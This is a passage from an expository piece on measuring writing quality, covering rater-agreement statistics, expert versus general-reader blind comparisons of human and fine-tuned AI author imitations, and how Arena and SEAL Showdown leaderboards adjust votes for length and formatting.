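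| Funniness | alpha 0.12 | 20 per text | 10,000 texts | Spangher and colleagues |
| Readability of a passage | median pairwise kappa 0.50 | 7 | 30 passages | Spangher and colleagues |
| Quality of a mathematical explanation | split-half correlation 0.78 to 0.80 | 16 mathematicians, 32 undergraduates | 10 explanations | Spangher and colleagues |

### Explanations, and why the figures are not comparable

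Explanations have the highest figure in the table. The 16 mathematicians and the 32 undergraduates compared the ten explanations in pairs, and each group made 320 comparisons. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues also report extremely high agreement among 38 mathematicians who compared several proofs of the same proposition.

A split-half correlation measures agreement between the average scores of two groups of raters, whereas kappa and alpha measure agreement between individual raters. The researcher divides the raters into two halves, averages each half's ratings of each explanation, and correlates the two sets of averages.

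In an experiment on sarcasm in synthetic speech, also in the collection by Spangher and colleagues, the intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical ratings) was 0.15 for a single listener and 0.92 for the average of all 66. This increase matches the Spearman-Brown formula. By the same formula, if 32 people each scored every explanation, a correlation of 0.8 between two halves of 16 would require a reliability of only 0.2 per person. The correlation for explanations could therefore be high even if individuals agree little, so we can't conclude that people agree more about explanations than about the coherence of stories.

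The average is the right figure for an evaluator who will always use a panel of that size, but one who plans to ask a single doctor needs the figure for one doctor.

### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is an OpenAI benchmark built from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of its tasks, other people from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. The graders considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. Two human graders agreed 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time.

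Each grader's verdict $H$ is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is then the average of

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

so a tie and a win count as half an agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues don't correct for chance, because they consider kappa and alpha less suitable for ordered scores. Alpha can handle ordered scores, however, and their formula is already $1 - D_o$, with the gap between two verdicts as the distance. Only the expected disagreement is missing.

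We can estimate alpha roughly by comparing the 70.8% agreement with what chance would produce. Graders who picked the model or the human at random, with no ties, would agree 50% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.42. Graders who picked at random among all three verdicts would agree 55.6% of the time, which gives an alpha of about 0.34. By these estimates, experienced professionals agree about as much as the fiction experts did.

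Correcting for chance also makes the automated grader look worse. Its raw agreement is only five percentage points below that of the human graders, but its agreement above chance is between two-thirds and three-quarters of theirs. Both raw figures were highest for weak models. Their work usually lost, so one verdict dominated and chance agreement was higher too.

### Experts and novices

Experts sometimes agree with each other more than crowd raters do. In the studies that Spangher and colleagues collected, experts rating the credibility of news articles had alphas of 0.75 to 0.83, compared with 0.44 to 0.48 for a crowd. For the quality of summaries, though, the crowd agreed more, with an alpha of 0.49 compared with 0.41 for experts.

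Experts and non-experts can each agree among themselves without agreeing with each other. The poets and students in Kaufman and colleagues' study each formed a reliable panel, but their average ratings of the same poems barely correlated. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) compared average expert and crowd ratings of arguments and found alphas of up to 0.53 on question-and-answer forums, but no more than 0.21 on debate forums. An evaluator who replaces experts with crowdworkers may therefore measure something else, even if the crowdworkers agree well with one another.

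### What low agreement can mean

Raters can disagree because a vague criterion leads them to answer different questions, or because they are careless or tired. They can also understand the question, read closely and still disagree because they like different things. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) takes this last view of arguments, that people with different values and life experiences can be expected to disagree about which ones are good.

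A low kappa looks the same in all three cases. In an example from *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, one annotator missed the irony in an argument and rated its effectiveness as very weak, while another noticed the irony and thought it made the argument highly effective. Readers can't tell from the scores alone that the first annotator had misread the text.

An evaluator can detect carelessness by repeating the ratings, as in the earlier example of the 60/40 vote. The winemaker Robert Hodgson tested judges at the California State Fair wine competition in a similar way, by including three glasses from the same bottle in a long series of wines. About one judge in ten scored all three within a single medal category, and another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine both a bronze and a gold. When judges are this inconsistent, their disagreements with each other may have little to do with differences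 in taste.

Repeated ratings also let the evaluator calculate how much of taste is private, by extending the error model from Chew and colleagues:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + a_i + \tau_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the part of text $j$'s score that all raters share, $a_i$ is how lenient rater $i$ is, $\tau_{ij}$ is that rater's lasting private opinion of the text, and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ is the noise on occasion $t$. Once the evaluator has removed leniency, two raters have only $\mu_j$ in common, while one rater's two scores also share $\tau_{ij}$. If the correlation is $r_b$ between raters and $r_w$ within a rater, the private share of lasting opinion is

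$$\frac{\sigma_\tau^2}{\sigma_\mu^2 + \sigma_\tau^2} = 1 - \frac{r_b}{r_w}$$

Suppose two panels both have a correlation of 0.3 between raters. In the first panel, each rater's own scores correlate at 0.35 from one month to the next, so private taste accounts for only 14% of lasting opinion and most of the disagreement is noise. In the second panel, each rater's own scores correlate at 0.8, so private taste accounts for 63% of lasting opinion.

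The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp had people rate the attractiveness of faces more than once, and found that private and shared taste contributed about equally to their judgments. Other researchers had believed that standards of attractiveness were mostly shared, partly because they misread the high Cronbach's alphas of large panels. Edward Vessel and colleagues later found that people shared taste more for faces and landscapes than for buildings and paintings. Private taste may also be strong for prose, since people make it as they do buildings and paintings, but this is a guess.

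Asking raters to score the same responses again can't show whether they disagree because of personal taste or because the criterion is vague. One rater may take "clear" to mean short while another takes it to mean complete, and each will repeat their own scores next month. The evaluator can test whether the criterion is vague by giving a random half of the raters a sharper definition with worked examples, then comparing agreement within each half.

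| Main cause of disagreement | Same rater, second time | Different raters, original wording | Different raters, sharper definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Low agreement | Low agreement | Still low |
| Vague criterion | High agreement | Low agreement | Higher |
| Different tastes | High agreement | Low agreement | Still low |

Real panels usually mix all three causes. Wachsmuth and colleagues obtained higher alphas with their new guidelines, which suggests that the first definitions were vague. But they also changed the texts, the raters and the scale, so it's hard to say how much the guidelines contributed. A sharper definition can also produce agreement by imposing a convention, which was Hennessey and colleagues' objection to training judges. Asking raters in a separate question which text they prefer would show whether their tastes still differ.

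### Whether words can convey the quality to a model

Evaluators who give a written rubric to a model judge assume that words can convey the quality they care about. Spangher and colleagues tested how well models can convey such criteria to one another, using 1,270 criteria from eight domains, including humour, creative writing, news pages and peer review.

Take the criterion "the joke ends with a surprise". The test has four steps:

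1. One model, the transmitter, receives the criterion as a prompt and marks a set of jokes yes or no.
2. A second model, the receiver, gets 30 of the jokes with their marks, but not the prompt, and writes a rule that would explain the marks.
3. A model uses the reconstructed rule to mark jokes that were not among the 30.
4. The researchers compare these marks with the ones that the original prompt produces.

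If $m$ stands for the original marks and $m'$ for the marks from the reconstructed rule, the score is their mutual information:

$$I(m; m') = \sum_{m,\,m'} p(m, m') \log_2 \frac{p(m, m')}{p(m)\,p(m')}$$

The score is 0 if the two sets of marks are unrelated, and 1 bit if they match perfectly and half of them are yes. The test uses no human labels, so two models can score well by sharing a wrong rule. Where human labels existed, prompts with higher scores tended to match them better, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.68.

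A badly worded prompt could make any criterion look hard to convey. To reduce this risk, Spangher and colleagues searched for the best wording by building prompts from short fragments and keeping those that helped. They also planted rules that a program can check, such as "this text contains at least one question mark", to see how well the models do when the rule is easy to state.

They then asked whether stronger models would do better, using 14 open models with between 1.2 and 73 billion parameters. For each criterion they plotted the models' results $y$ against a measure of capability $z$, and fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve:

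$$y = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(z - z_0)}}$$

The ceiling $L$ is the level at which the curve flattens. For 321 criteria, the curve reached the level that the best models achieved on the planted rules. For another 884, the curve was still rising with capability. The remaining 65 were capped, meaning their curves flattened below that level.

The criteria that models already convey tend to concern a small part of the text, such as a setup and its punchline. Those still rising often involve the whole text, such as whether a fictional world is consistent. The capped criteria more often depend on who wrote the text and for whom, as with a comedian's persona. Of these 65 capped criteria, 41 concern humour. Adding examples to the prompts barely helped.

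The split is less reliable than it looks. The main text describes $y$ as how well the criterion was recovered, but the appendix describes it as agreement between a model's marks and the consensus of the other models. Under the appendix's definition, a model that understood the criterion better than the others could score worse. GPT-5.6, which is far stronger than the 14 models, raised none of the capped criteria to the level of the planted rules, but it did so for only one of 65 comparison criteria. Other measures of capability changed the number of capped criteria from 65 to 12 or 273. When Spangher and colleagues analysed two halves of the texts separately, only 15 of the 65 criteria were capped in both.

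Some of the humour criteria may have been capped because Spangher and colleagues used short jokes from Reddit. A one-line joke can't show a persona that a comedian keeps up over many performances. With longer published humour pieces, recovery improved more for the capped criteria than for the comparison criteria.

Spangher and colleagues also looked for evidence that people agree on the capped criteria, and found studies for 37. Agreement was high (0.80 or more) for eight, moderate (0.40 to 0.79) for 20 and low for nine. Five of the eight high figures are, or probably are, averages over many people or texts, so they are weak evidence that individuals agree. Without those five, agreement was still at least moderate for 23 of 32 criteria.

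People agreed less on the criteria that models already convey or are getting better at conveying. Spangher and colleagues found studies for 679 of these criteria, and agreement was low for 53% of them. Many of the low results come from the 14 story tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues, and without those tests the share falls to 41%. Most of the studies measured something only loosely related to the criterion, such as the quality of a whole manuscript instead of one aspect of it.

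Despite these problems, the comparison suggests that different qualities can be difficult for models and for people. People disagree about how funny a joke is, but models can pass each other a rule for judging it, though that rule may not match what any particular person means by funny. People largely agree on the target of a satirical meme, while the criterion for choosing a satirical target was capped for the models.

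The high human figures come almost entirely from trained coders who worked from a fixed, written codebook. The coders presumably also knew the politicians, communities and running jokes that the codebook didn't explain. An evaluator who copies the same codebook into a prompt can't assume that a model will apply it the same way.

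## Blind comparisons: experts and general readers on the same texts

In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, poets and students disagreed about the same poems, so an evaluator may be able to change a result by changing the raters. A blind comparison tests this directly. Two groups of readers see the same pairs of texts without knowing who wrote them, and each reader picks the better text in each pair. If the groups choose differently, the difference can't come from the texts, because both groups read the same ones.

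*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a comparison of this kind on literary prose, done partly for legal reasons. When American courts decide whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books, they consider whether the model's output could replace those books in the market, which depends on whether readers like it.

### The experiment

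Chakrabarty and colleagues compared human and AI imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. For each author they prepared a prompt with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of one further passage. The task was to turn that summary into an excerpt of up to 450 words in the author's voice. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative-writing programmes, nearly all with or studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), together wrote three excerpts per author. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, each wrote one per author from the same prompt.

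A second set of AI excerpts came from fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected texts. For each of 30 living authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works as e-books and cut them into short passages. They had GPT-4o summarise each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the author's prose. They excluded from the training data the passage that the competitors had to imitate. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, which was compared with all three human excerpts for that author.

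The same 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from Britain and the United States, recruited on Prolific, a website for paid research participants. To judge quality, a reader saw one human and one AI excerpt and chose the better written, considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness. To judge stylistic fidelity, the reader also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. Three experts and about 20 general readers judged each pair, which produced 10,920 choices in all.

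The results are reported as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. In the antibiotics example, response B won 60 of 100 votes, so its odds were 60/40, or 1.5, and the odds for A were 40/60, or 0.67. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.25. For an AI excerpt that wins with probability $p$, the calculation is

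$$\text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

A ratio of 1 is a tie, and anything above 1 favours the AI. Because of the square, these ratios look more lopsided than the votes behind them. A ratio of 8.16 means that the AI won 74% of the time, which is slightly less than three wins for every loss, not eight.

The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt, with the odds ratio in brackets. The percentages for prompted text are averages over the three models.

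| Question | AI text | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylistic fidelity | Prompted | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Writing quality | Prompted | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Stylistic fidelity | Fine-tuned | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |
| Writing quality | Fine-tuned | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |

### Where the two groups split

For prompted text, experts and general readers reached opposite verdicts on quality. The gap was widest for GPT-4o, whose excerpts won 19% of the experts' choices and 62% of the general readers'. Claude's excerpts won 43% of the experts' choices, which is within the margin of error of a tie. The experts' choices would rank Claude first among the three models, while the general readers chose it about as often as GPT-4o.

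After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI on both questions, with most of the change coming from the experts. On quality, GPT-4o's share of the experts' choices rose from 19% to 58%, while its share of general readers' choices rose from 62% to 70%. These comparisons are approximate because the figures before fine-tuning cover 50 authors and those after it cover 30. General readers still favoured the fine-tuned text by a wider margin than the experts did.

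The experts' 58% is a small lead, and its margin of error, from 52% to 64%, is probably too narrow. The experts made 270 choices about only 30 AI excerpts, nine for each excerpt. The statistical model accounts for repeated choices by the same reader but not for repeated choices about the same excerpt, so a few unusually good excerpts could explain the lead.

The fine-tuned models also had advantages over the human writers. Chakrabarty and colleagues generated a new excerpt when a model's excerpt left out required content, and they used GPT-4o to correct grammar and awkward phrasing. One human excerpt in the paper still contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". The models had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 passages and whatever they had read before. These advantages weaken the claim that AI outwrites trained writers, but they matter less for comparing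 raters, because the experts and general readers saw the same texts.

Pooling the two groups would have hidden the disagreement. In the results for individual authors, general readers cast 63 of the 72 votes on each question. The fine-tuned model won a majority of these combined votes on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but those majorities are little evidence of what the experts thought.

Earlier results for general readers were less clear. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) covers the same 28 experts but only 131 general readers, and counts the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual choices. For prompted text, a majority of general readers favoured the AI in 56% of pairs on quality and 47% on style, and neither figure is clearly different from half. After fine-tuning, the experts and general readers no longer differed significantly.

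With 516 general readers, it became clear that they preferred prompted AI text on quality and that a gap between the groups remained after fine-tuning. Adding participants after analysing a smaller sample makes it easier to find a difference by luck. The gap on style therefore calls for caution, since chance alone would produce one that large about twice in 100 experiments. The evidence for the general readers' preference on quality is far stronger, so there is little reason to doubt it on these grounds.

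Counting majorities also makes the experts look more united. On quality, a majority of experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of prompted pairs, compared with 73% of individual choices. If three experts each independently had a 73% chance of choosing the human text, a majority would choose it 82% of the time, so the two papers' different figures reflect much the same expert opinion.

### Why the experts objected

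One of the passages to imitate was by the novelist Tony Tulathimutte. In it, a man named Kant emails his family, friends and colleagues to say that he is gay. He expects a catastrophe but gets heart emojis. The prompted GPT-4o version compares Kant's draft subject lines to tarot cards and the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle, and its last sentence explains what the reader has just understood. All three experts preferred the human version. They complained about the comparisons, and one objected that the ending spelled everything out.

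The three experts then compared the same human excerpt with the fine-tuned model's version, which is ruder and full of internet slang. All three now chose the AI version, mostly for its distinctive voice. A general reader who compared the same two excerpts had to reread the AI version to follow it, and preferred the simple language of the human one.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the reasons readers had to write after each choice. General readers mostly praised text that flowed well and was easy to follow. One of them, judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, asked why the sentences were so unbearably long, although Wallace is known for long sentences. The experts wrote more (126 words on average, compared with 79) and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view and asked whether an image contributed to the meaning.

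The wording of the question may have shaped these reasons. It listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as qualities to consider, and the general reader who disliked the slang praised the other excerpt as "effective, fluent and coherent". The same readers might have reached a different verdict if the question had also mentioned originality.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also looked for a measurable feature that could explain the experts' choices. They ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were less likely to choose prompted excerpts with higher Pangram scores, while general readers showed no such tendency.

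The researchers suspected clichés, so they had Claude Opus 4.1 list the possible ones in each excerpt. Two of the researchers then separately marked the real clichés, and a phrase counted only if both had marked it. Cliché density is the percentage of an excerpt's words that belong to these phrases. Across all 330 excerpts, it correlated with the Pangram score at 0.60.

A mediation analysis estimates how much of the link between the Pangram scores and the readers' choices runs through features of the text, such as cliché density. One regression relates the scores to these features, and a second predicts the readers' choices from the scores and features together. Multiplying the relevant coefficients gives the part of the link that runs through clichés. Among the experts, clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link for prompted text and 1.3% after fine-tuning; the latter is indistinguishable from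 zero.

This is weak evidence that clichés caused the experts' dislike. The researchers estimate that clichés account for less than a fifth of the link in the prompted texts, and that three features together account for about a quarter. The analysis was exploratory, and nobody varied the clichés while keeping the rest of an excerpt the same. Clichés may simply accompany other things experts dislike, such as needless explanation.

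The Pangram score is also a problematic measure because it nearly duplicates authorship. Pangram gave nearly every prompted AI excerpt a score close to 1 and nearly every human excerpt a score close to 0. On the statistical model's logarithmic scale, a full point of Pangram score is associated with a drop of 2.01 in the experts' quality judgments, and AI authorship with a drop of 2.02. The finding that the experts disliked detectable text therefore adds little to the finding that they disliked the AI text. Once the AI was fine-tuned, Pangram flagged only about one excerpt in 30, so there was hardly any variation left to analyse.

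An experimenter could settle this by having an editor remove the clichés from a random half of the AI excerpts and change nothing else. If the experts chose the edited excerpts more often than the unedited ones, clichés would be part of the cause. For now, the experts' written reasons are better evidence than the mediation analysis, because several experts independently objected to the same phrases. But people can be wrong about their own reasons, and experts who already suspected that a machine wrote an excerpt may have looked for faults in it.

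### Guessing the author

Readers' guesses about who wrote a text could undermine blind comparisons. The journalist Max Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that blind preference tests often measure these guesses. He starts with a 2024 study in which Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people to tell AI-generated poems from human ones. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Read takes this to mean that they noticed a difference in style and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Porter and Machery propose that non-experts liked the AI poems more because they were simpler, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence.

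Read adds that when researchers label the texts, people consistently prefer the one labelled human, even if AI wrote it. On his account, readers guess the author from the style and then prefer the text that seems human. People who choose the smoother text may therefore not care much for smoothness, and might start choosing clumsier prose if they came to associate smoothness with chatbots.

Read was writing about a quiz that *The New York Times* published in March 2026. More than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this as independent support for their findings. But the readers chose to take part, and a large sample doesn't correct for self-selection. The quiz also openly asked whether AI or humans write better, so readers knew that some passages were AI-written and had every reason to try to identify them.

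The readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment had less reason to guess where the excerpts came from, because nothing on the screen indicated their source. Read's account still fits the results on quality quite well. Experts who recognise a chatbot's style would reject the prompted text but accept the fine-tuned text, which lacks that style. General readers who assume smooth prose is human would favour the AI text even before fine-tuning.

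This explanation fits the results on stylistic fidelity less well. A reader can compare two imitations with an original without guessing who wrote them, and the experts chose the fine-tuned AI more often for stylistic fidelity than for quality. The general readers' reasons also concern ease of reading, though a guess about authorship could influence someone who never mentions it.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that fine-tuning makes AI writing indistinguishable even to trained writers. Their experiment can't show this, because the judges chose the text they preferred and did not have to say who wrote it. A reader can recognise AI writing and still prefer it. Asking readers after each choice to guess which text was AI-written would show whether those who guessed wrong chose differently from those who guessed right. The experimenter could also tell a random half of the readers, truthfully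 or not, that the same kind of author wrote both texts. If Read is right, the preference for AI text should shrink in that group.

Even without labels, readers may be able to tell which text is AI-written from clues in the writing, depending on what they have read before. Someone who uses chatbots every day may recognise a phrase that chatbots often use, while someone who rarely uses them may find it fresh. Familiarity with the imitated author also matters. An expert who has read several of Han Kang's novels can compare an excerpt with all of them, but a reader who has never heard of her can compare it only with the passage shown alongside it.

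The experts became less confident in their own judgement when they learned who had written what. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 some weeks after the experiment and showed each 15 pairs. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred an AI excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five the writer had preferred an AI excerpt to a colleague's. One writer was "pretty horrified" not to have recognised the AI. Another admitted to looking mainly for readability and worried about passing over more unusual work. Some began to value writing more for the process and intention behind it and less for the quality of the prose.

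These interviews don't show how good the experts' judgement is, because the writers saw only pairs the AI had won, which would shake anyone's confidence. But if these writers value a story partly because a person worked on it, a blind choice leaves out something they care about. An evaluator who only wants to compare the prose should still hide the author, though one who wants to predict which novels people will buy may need to reveal it. Chakrabarty and colleagues say they can't tell from their experiment whether the preference for AI text would last if readers knew who or what wrote each text.

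This is a smaller problem for most chatbot responses, because users already know a machine wrote them. A comparison between two models' replies involves no human author, although the more human-sounding reply may still have an advantage.

### Whose taste should count

One argument for relying on experts is that they point to particular lines and agree with one another much more than the general readers do. Their objections to the tarot cards and the spaghetti also resemble Hume's warning that florid writing pleases at first and then loses its appeal. A teacher of writing has seen hundreds of stories with the same kind of simile, and may already be as bored with it as other readers will become. On this view, an expert's verdict predicts what the audience will like after reading more.

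The experts' judgments may reflect their shared training as well as their skill. All 28 lived in the United States and were between 25 and 35 years old, and nearly all came from the same kind of programme. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the literary critic Mark McGurl, who describes how such programmes taught "show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s and then moved on to "find your voice". An expert who objects that an excerpt tells too much, or praises another for its voice, may be applying the standards of a particular school and period, and those standards changed within a generation. The experts had also written the competing texts, so they were judging work by people with similar training who had responded to similar prompts.

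General readers' judgments matter for a simpler reason, which is that the text is written for them. If most people who buy novels prefer the AI excerpt, a court that wants to know whether AI could take sales from authors has little reason to ask MFA students. Similarly, a patient who understands a hospital leaflet is no worse off if a novelist would dislike the wording.

The 516 general readers were not quite the audience either. They had degrees and were recruited through Prolific, but that doesn't mean they read Han Kang, and people who buy her books may want the difficulty that others find tiresome. They also hardly agreed with one another, so the majority preference describes few of them well. Some of that disagreement could be carelessness, since they earned about $15 an hour, while the experts earned $75 for ten comparisons of quality. But random answers would move the result towards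 a tie, so they can't explain why general readers favoured the AI. Skimming might explain it, if smooth prose loses less than difficult prose when read quickly.

The short excerpts make the dispute harder to settle. A 450-word passage can show voice and phrasing, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that it may not reflect plot, structure or character development. A reader amused by one image like the overcooked noodle might give up on a novel with one on every page. Readers also don't normally compare two versions of the same story. They value books that they remember, reread or recommend to friends, and a choice made within minutes can't measure that.

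Longer reading could test both sides' predictions. An experimenter could give general readers several weeks of fiction by one of the prompted models, then have them repeat the original comparisons alongside a control group that had read something else. If their choices moved towards the experts', the experts would have been right about how the audience's taste would change, and a developer could use a small expert panel to predict it. If their choices stayed the same, the experts would just have different taste. Using a scoring model trained on the experts' preferences would then train a chatbot to write for the experts rather than for the people who use it.

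## Observed votes: what user preferences at scale measure

Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their general readers to compare texts the researchers had chosen. Two public leaderboards instead ask chatbot users to vote on answers to their own questions. They are Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, and SEAL Showdown, which the data-labelling company Scale AI launched in September 2025.

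### Who votes, on what and when

Arena still uses the blind vote that Chiang and colleagues described in 2024, according to its guide *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Voters are unpaid, and Arena argues that this makes their votes high-quality because they come from genuine interest. But it also means Arena doesn't choose its voters, and people who enjoy comparing chatbots are probably overrepresented.

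LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes votes from April to July 2025. On the website's new interface, about 26% of prompts concerned coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. The prompts were in more than 100 languages, with slightly over half in English. Because the overall score mostly reflects other tasks, the creative-writing score is a better guide to which model writes the best prose.

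After voting, a visitor can continue the conversation with two new models, both of which receive the winning answer as part of the history. About 70% of votes were the first in their session, but one session had 118 votes. The later votes changed some scores. Google's Gemini models won less often after the first vote, although the drop was smaller when the previous answer also came from a Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often in longer conversations.

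Arena now also collects votes from people who didn't come to compare models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary single-model chats into battles since March 2026 and has counted those votes since May. These chats have longer and harder prompts and more coding.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes how Showdown occasionally invites registered users of the company's chat application to compare two answers in the middle of a conversation, one from the model they were already using and one from a rival. Users can decline only before they see the answers, so that they don't skip difficult choices. They then choose left, right, "both good" or "both bad", and the conversation continues from the winner.

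Scale AI verifies its users and allows each person one account, so it knows more about them than Arena knows about its visitors. Scale AI's users have a median age of 31, and 89% have been to college, which Scale AI worked out from their CVs. About a third live in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. Around 60% have voted three times or fewer, and users with fewer than 20 votes account for 95% of the total, so a few frequent voters can't dominate the result.

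Showdown's prompts are mostly everyday conversation, and about 12% are coding. This mix affects which models do well. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, which is lengthy reasoning before answering. The thinking versions won more often on difficult prompts, but those prompts were too rare to improve the models' ranks.

Both companies must also deal with bad votes. Some Arena visitors ask the models who they are, which defeats the anonymity, so Arena discards these conversations (under 4% of votes). It also limits how often the most common prompts count, which removes another 10%, and drops voters whose choices look arbitrary.

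### What a gap in scores means

Arena reports its Bradley-Terry scores on the scale of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of $d$ points therefore predicts a win rate of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

On Arena's table in early September 2026, one model had 1507 points and another had 1492. A 15-point gap means that users comparing the two models would prefer the higher-ranked one about 52% of the time, leaving out ties. It would take more than 2,000 direct comparisons to distinguish such a small lead from an even split with the usual 95% confidence.

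Arena also uses each model's votes against all the others, so it doesn't need that many between any two. But readers still need to consider the margins of error in its ranks. Arena lists a "rank spread" beside each model, the range of ranks consistent with its score. Scale AI ranks a model first if no other model clearly beats it, second if one does, and so on. In the first table of its Showdown leaderboard, four models shared third place.

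### Style control

In August 2024 GPT-4o mini, a small model, stood sixth on Chatbot Arena while the much larger Claude 3 Opus stood sixteenth. This didn't match many people's experience of the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that started Chatbot Arena, examined whether length and formatting were responsible. Its method, style control, has four steps:

1. For each answer, count the tokens (words or pieces of words), headings, bold phrases and lists.
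2. For each of these features, take the difference between the two answers and divide it by their total. An answer of 40 tokens then differs a lot from one of 20, while 520 tokens hardly differ from 500. Rescale the results so that the features are comparable.
3. Add these differences, $z_1$ to $z_4$, to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln \frac{P(m \text{ beats } m')}{1 - P(m \text{ beats } m')} = \xi_m - \xi_{m'} + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

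4. Find the scores $\xi$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ that make the observed votes most probable, and publish $\xi$ as the adjusted score.

A regression that includes style features such as length can separate a model's effect on votes from the effect of its style, because each model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the coefficient for length is positive.

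Suppose again that model X wins 60% of its votes against Y, which makes the left-hand side of the equation about 0.41. Suppose also that X's answers are one unit longer on the rescaled measure and the coefficient for length is 0.25. Subtracting the length effect leaves about 0.16, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%. X is still ahead, but length accounted for more than half of its lead, which shrinks from 70 points to 27 on Arena's scale.

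The 0.25 is realistic, since LMSYS estimated 0.249 for length. The coefficients for lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019) were much smaller. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Most of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain more lists.

With all four features included, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth, and a version of ChatGPT stayed first.

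Scale AI found a similar pattern on Showdown. The left-hand answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes long answers, ranked first before style control and fourth after it.

Arena has since extended the method to emoji and emotional tone (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). It also uses the same technique for biases unrelated to style. In the battles it inserts into ordinary chats, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers, so Arena added a term to the equation for each bias.

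Arena now appears to apply style control by default to its scores for ordinary chat. In August 2025, it made unadjusted scores the default on its leaderboard for models that search the web, because style had different effects there. This implies that adjusted scores were the default elsewhere. When quoting an Arena score, it helps to check which version it is.

### When formatting is part of the quality

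Users may be right to like length and formatting. In the antibiotics example, the doctor chose the longer response for its list of symptoms. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow. If we subtract the effect of length and lists from the votes, we may also remove some of what made the answers good.

LMSYS accepts much of this. It gives the example of a reasoning problem where writing out the working makes the answer both longer and better. The regression treats this extra length the same as padding, because it applies a single length coefficient to every answer. LMSYS also says that what counts as a distortion is partly a matter of interpretation.

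Scale AI's adjustment for loading time raises the same problem. Showdown users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that they associated the wait with more careful thought, so it adjusts for loading time along with length and formatting. But answers also take longer to load when a model reasons for longer, and that reasoning may have improved them. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. Some of that drop may correct for users' bias toward slower answers, but some may remove credit for answers that were better because of the reasoning.

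The unadjusted score predicts which answers users will choose as the models write them. The adjusted score estimates which they would choose if both models wrote at the same length with the same formatting. The adjusted score matters because formatting is easy to change. For example, OpenAI's o3 often answered in plain text on Showdown, without headings or bold type, and Scale AI didn't ask it to format its answers differently. Adjusting for formatting alone raised o3 from ninth place to fifth. The adjusted rank is more useful to a company that plans to format the answers itself.

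This reply works less well for length. A developer can add headings to a text without changing a word, but halving its length requires choosing what to leave out. The adjusted score for a long-winded model therefore estimates how users would rate shorter answers that the model hasn't written, and nobody knows whether it would cut the padding or the useful parts.

An experiment could measure how much formatting affects votes by asking users to compare two versions of the same answer, one with headings and one without. Any preference would then have to come from the formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of this kind. These trials would not show whether formatting helps anyone understand the answer.

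### How few votes decide first place

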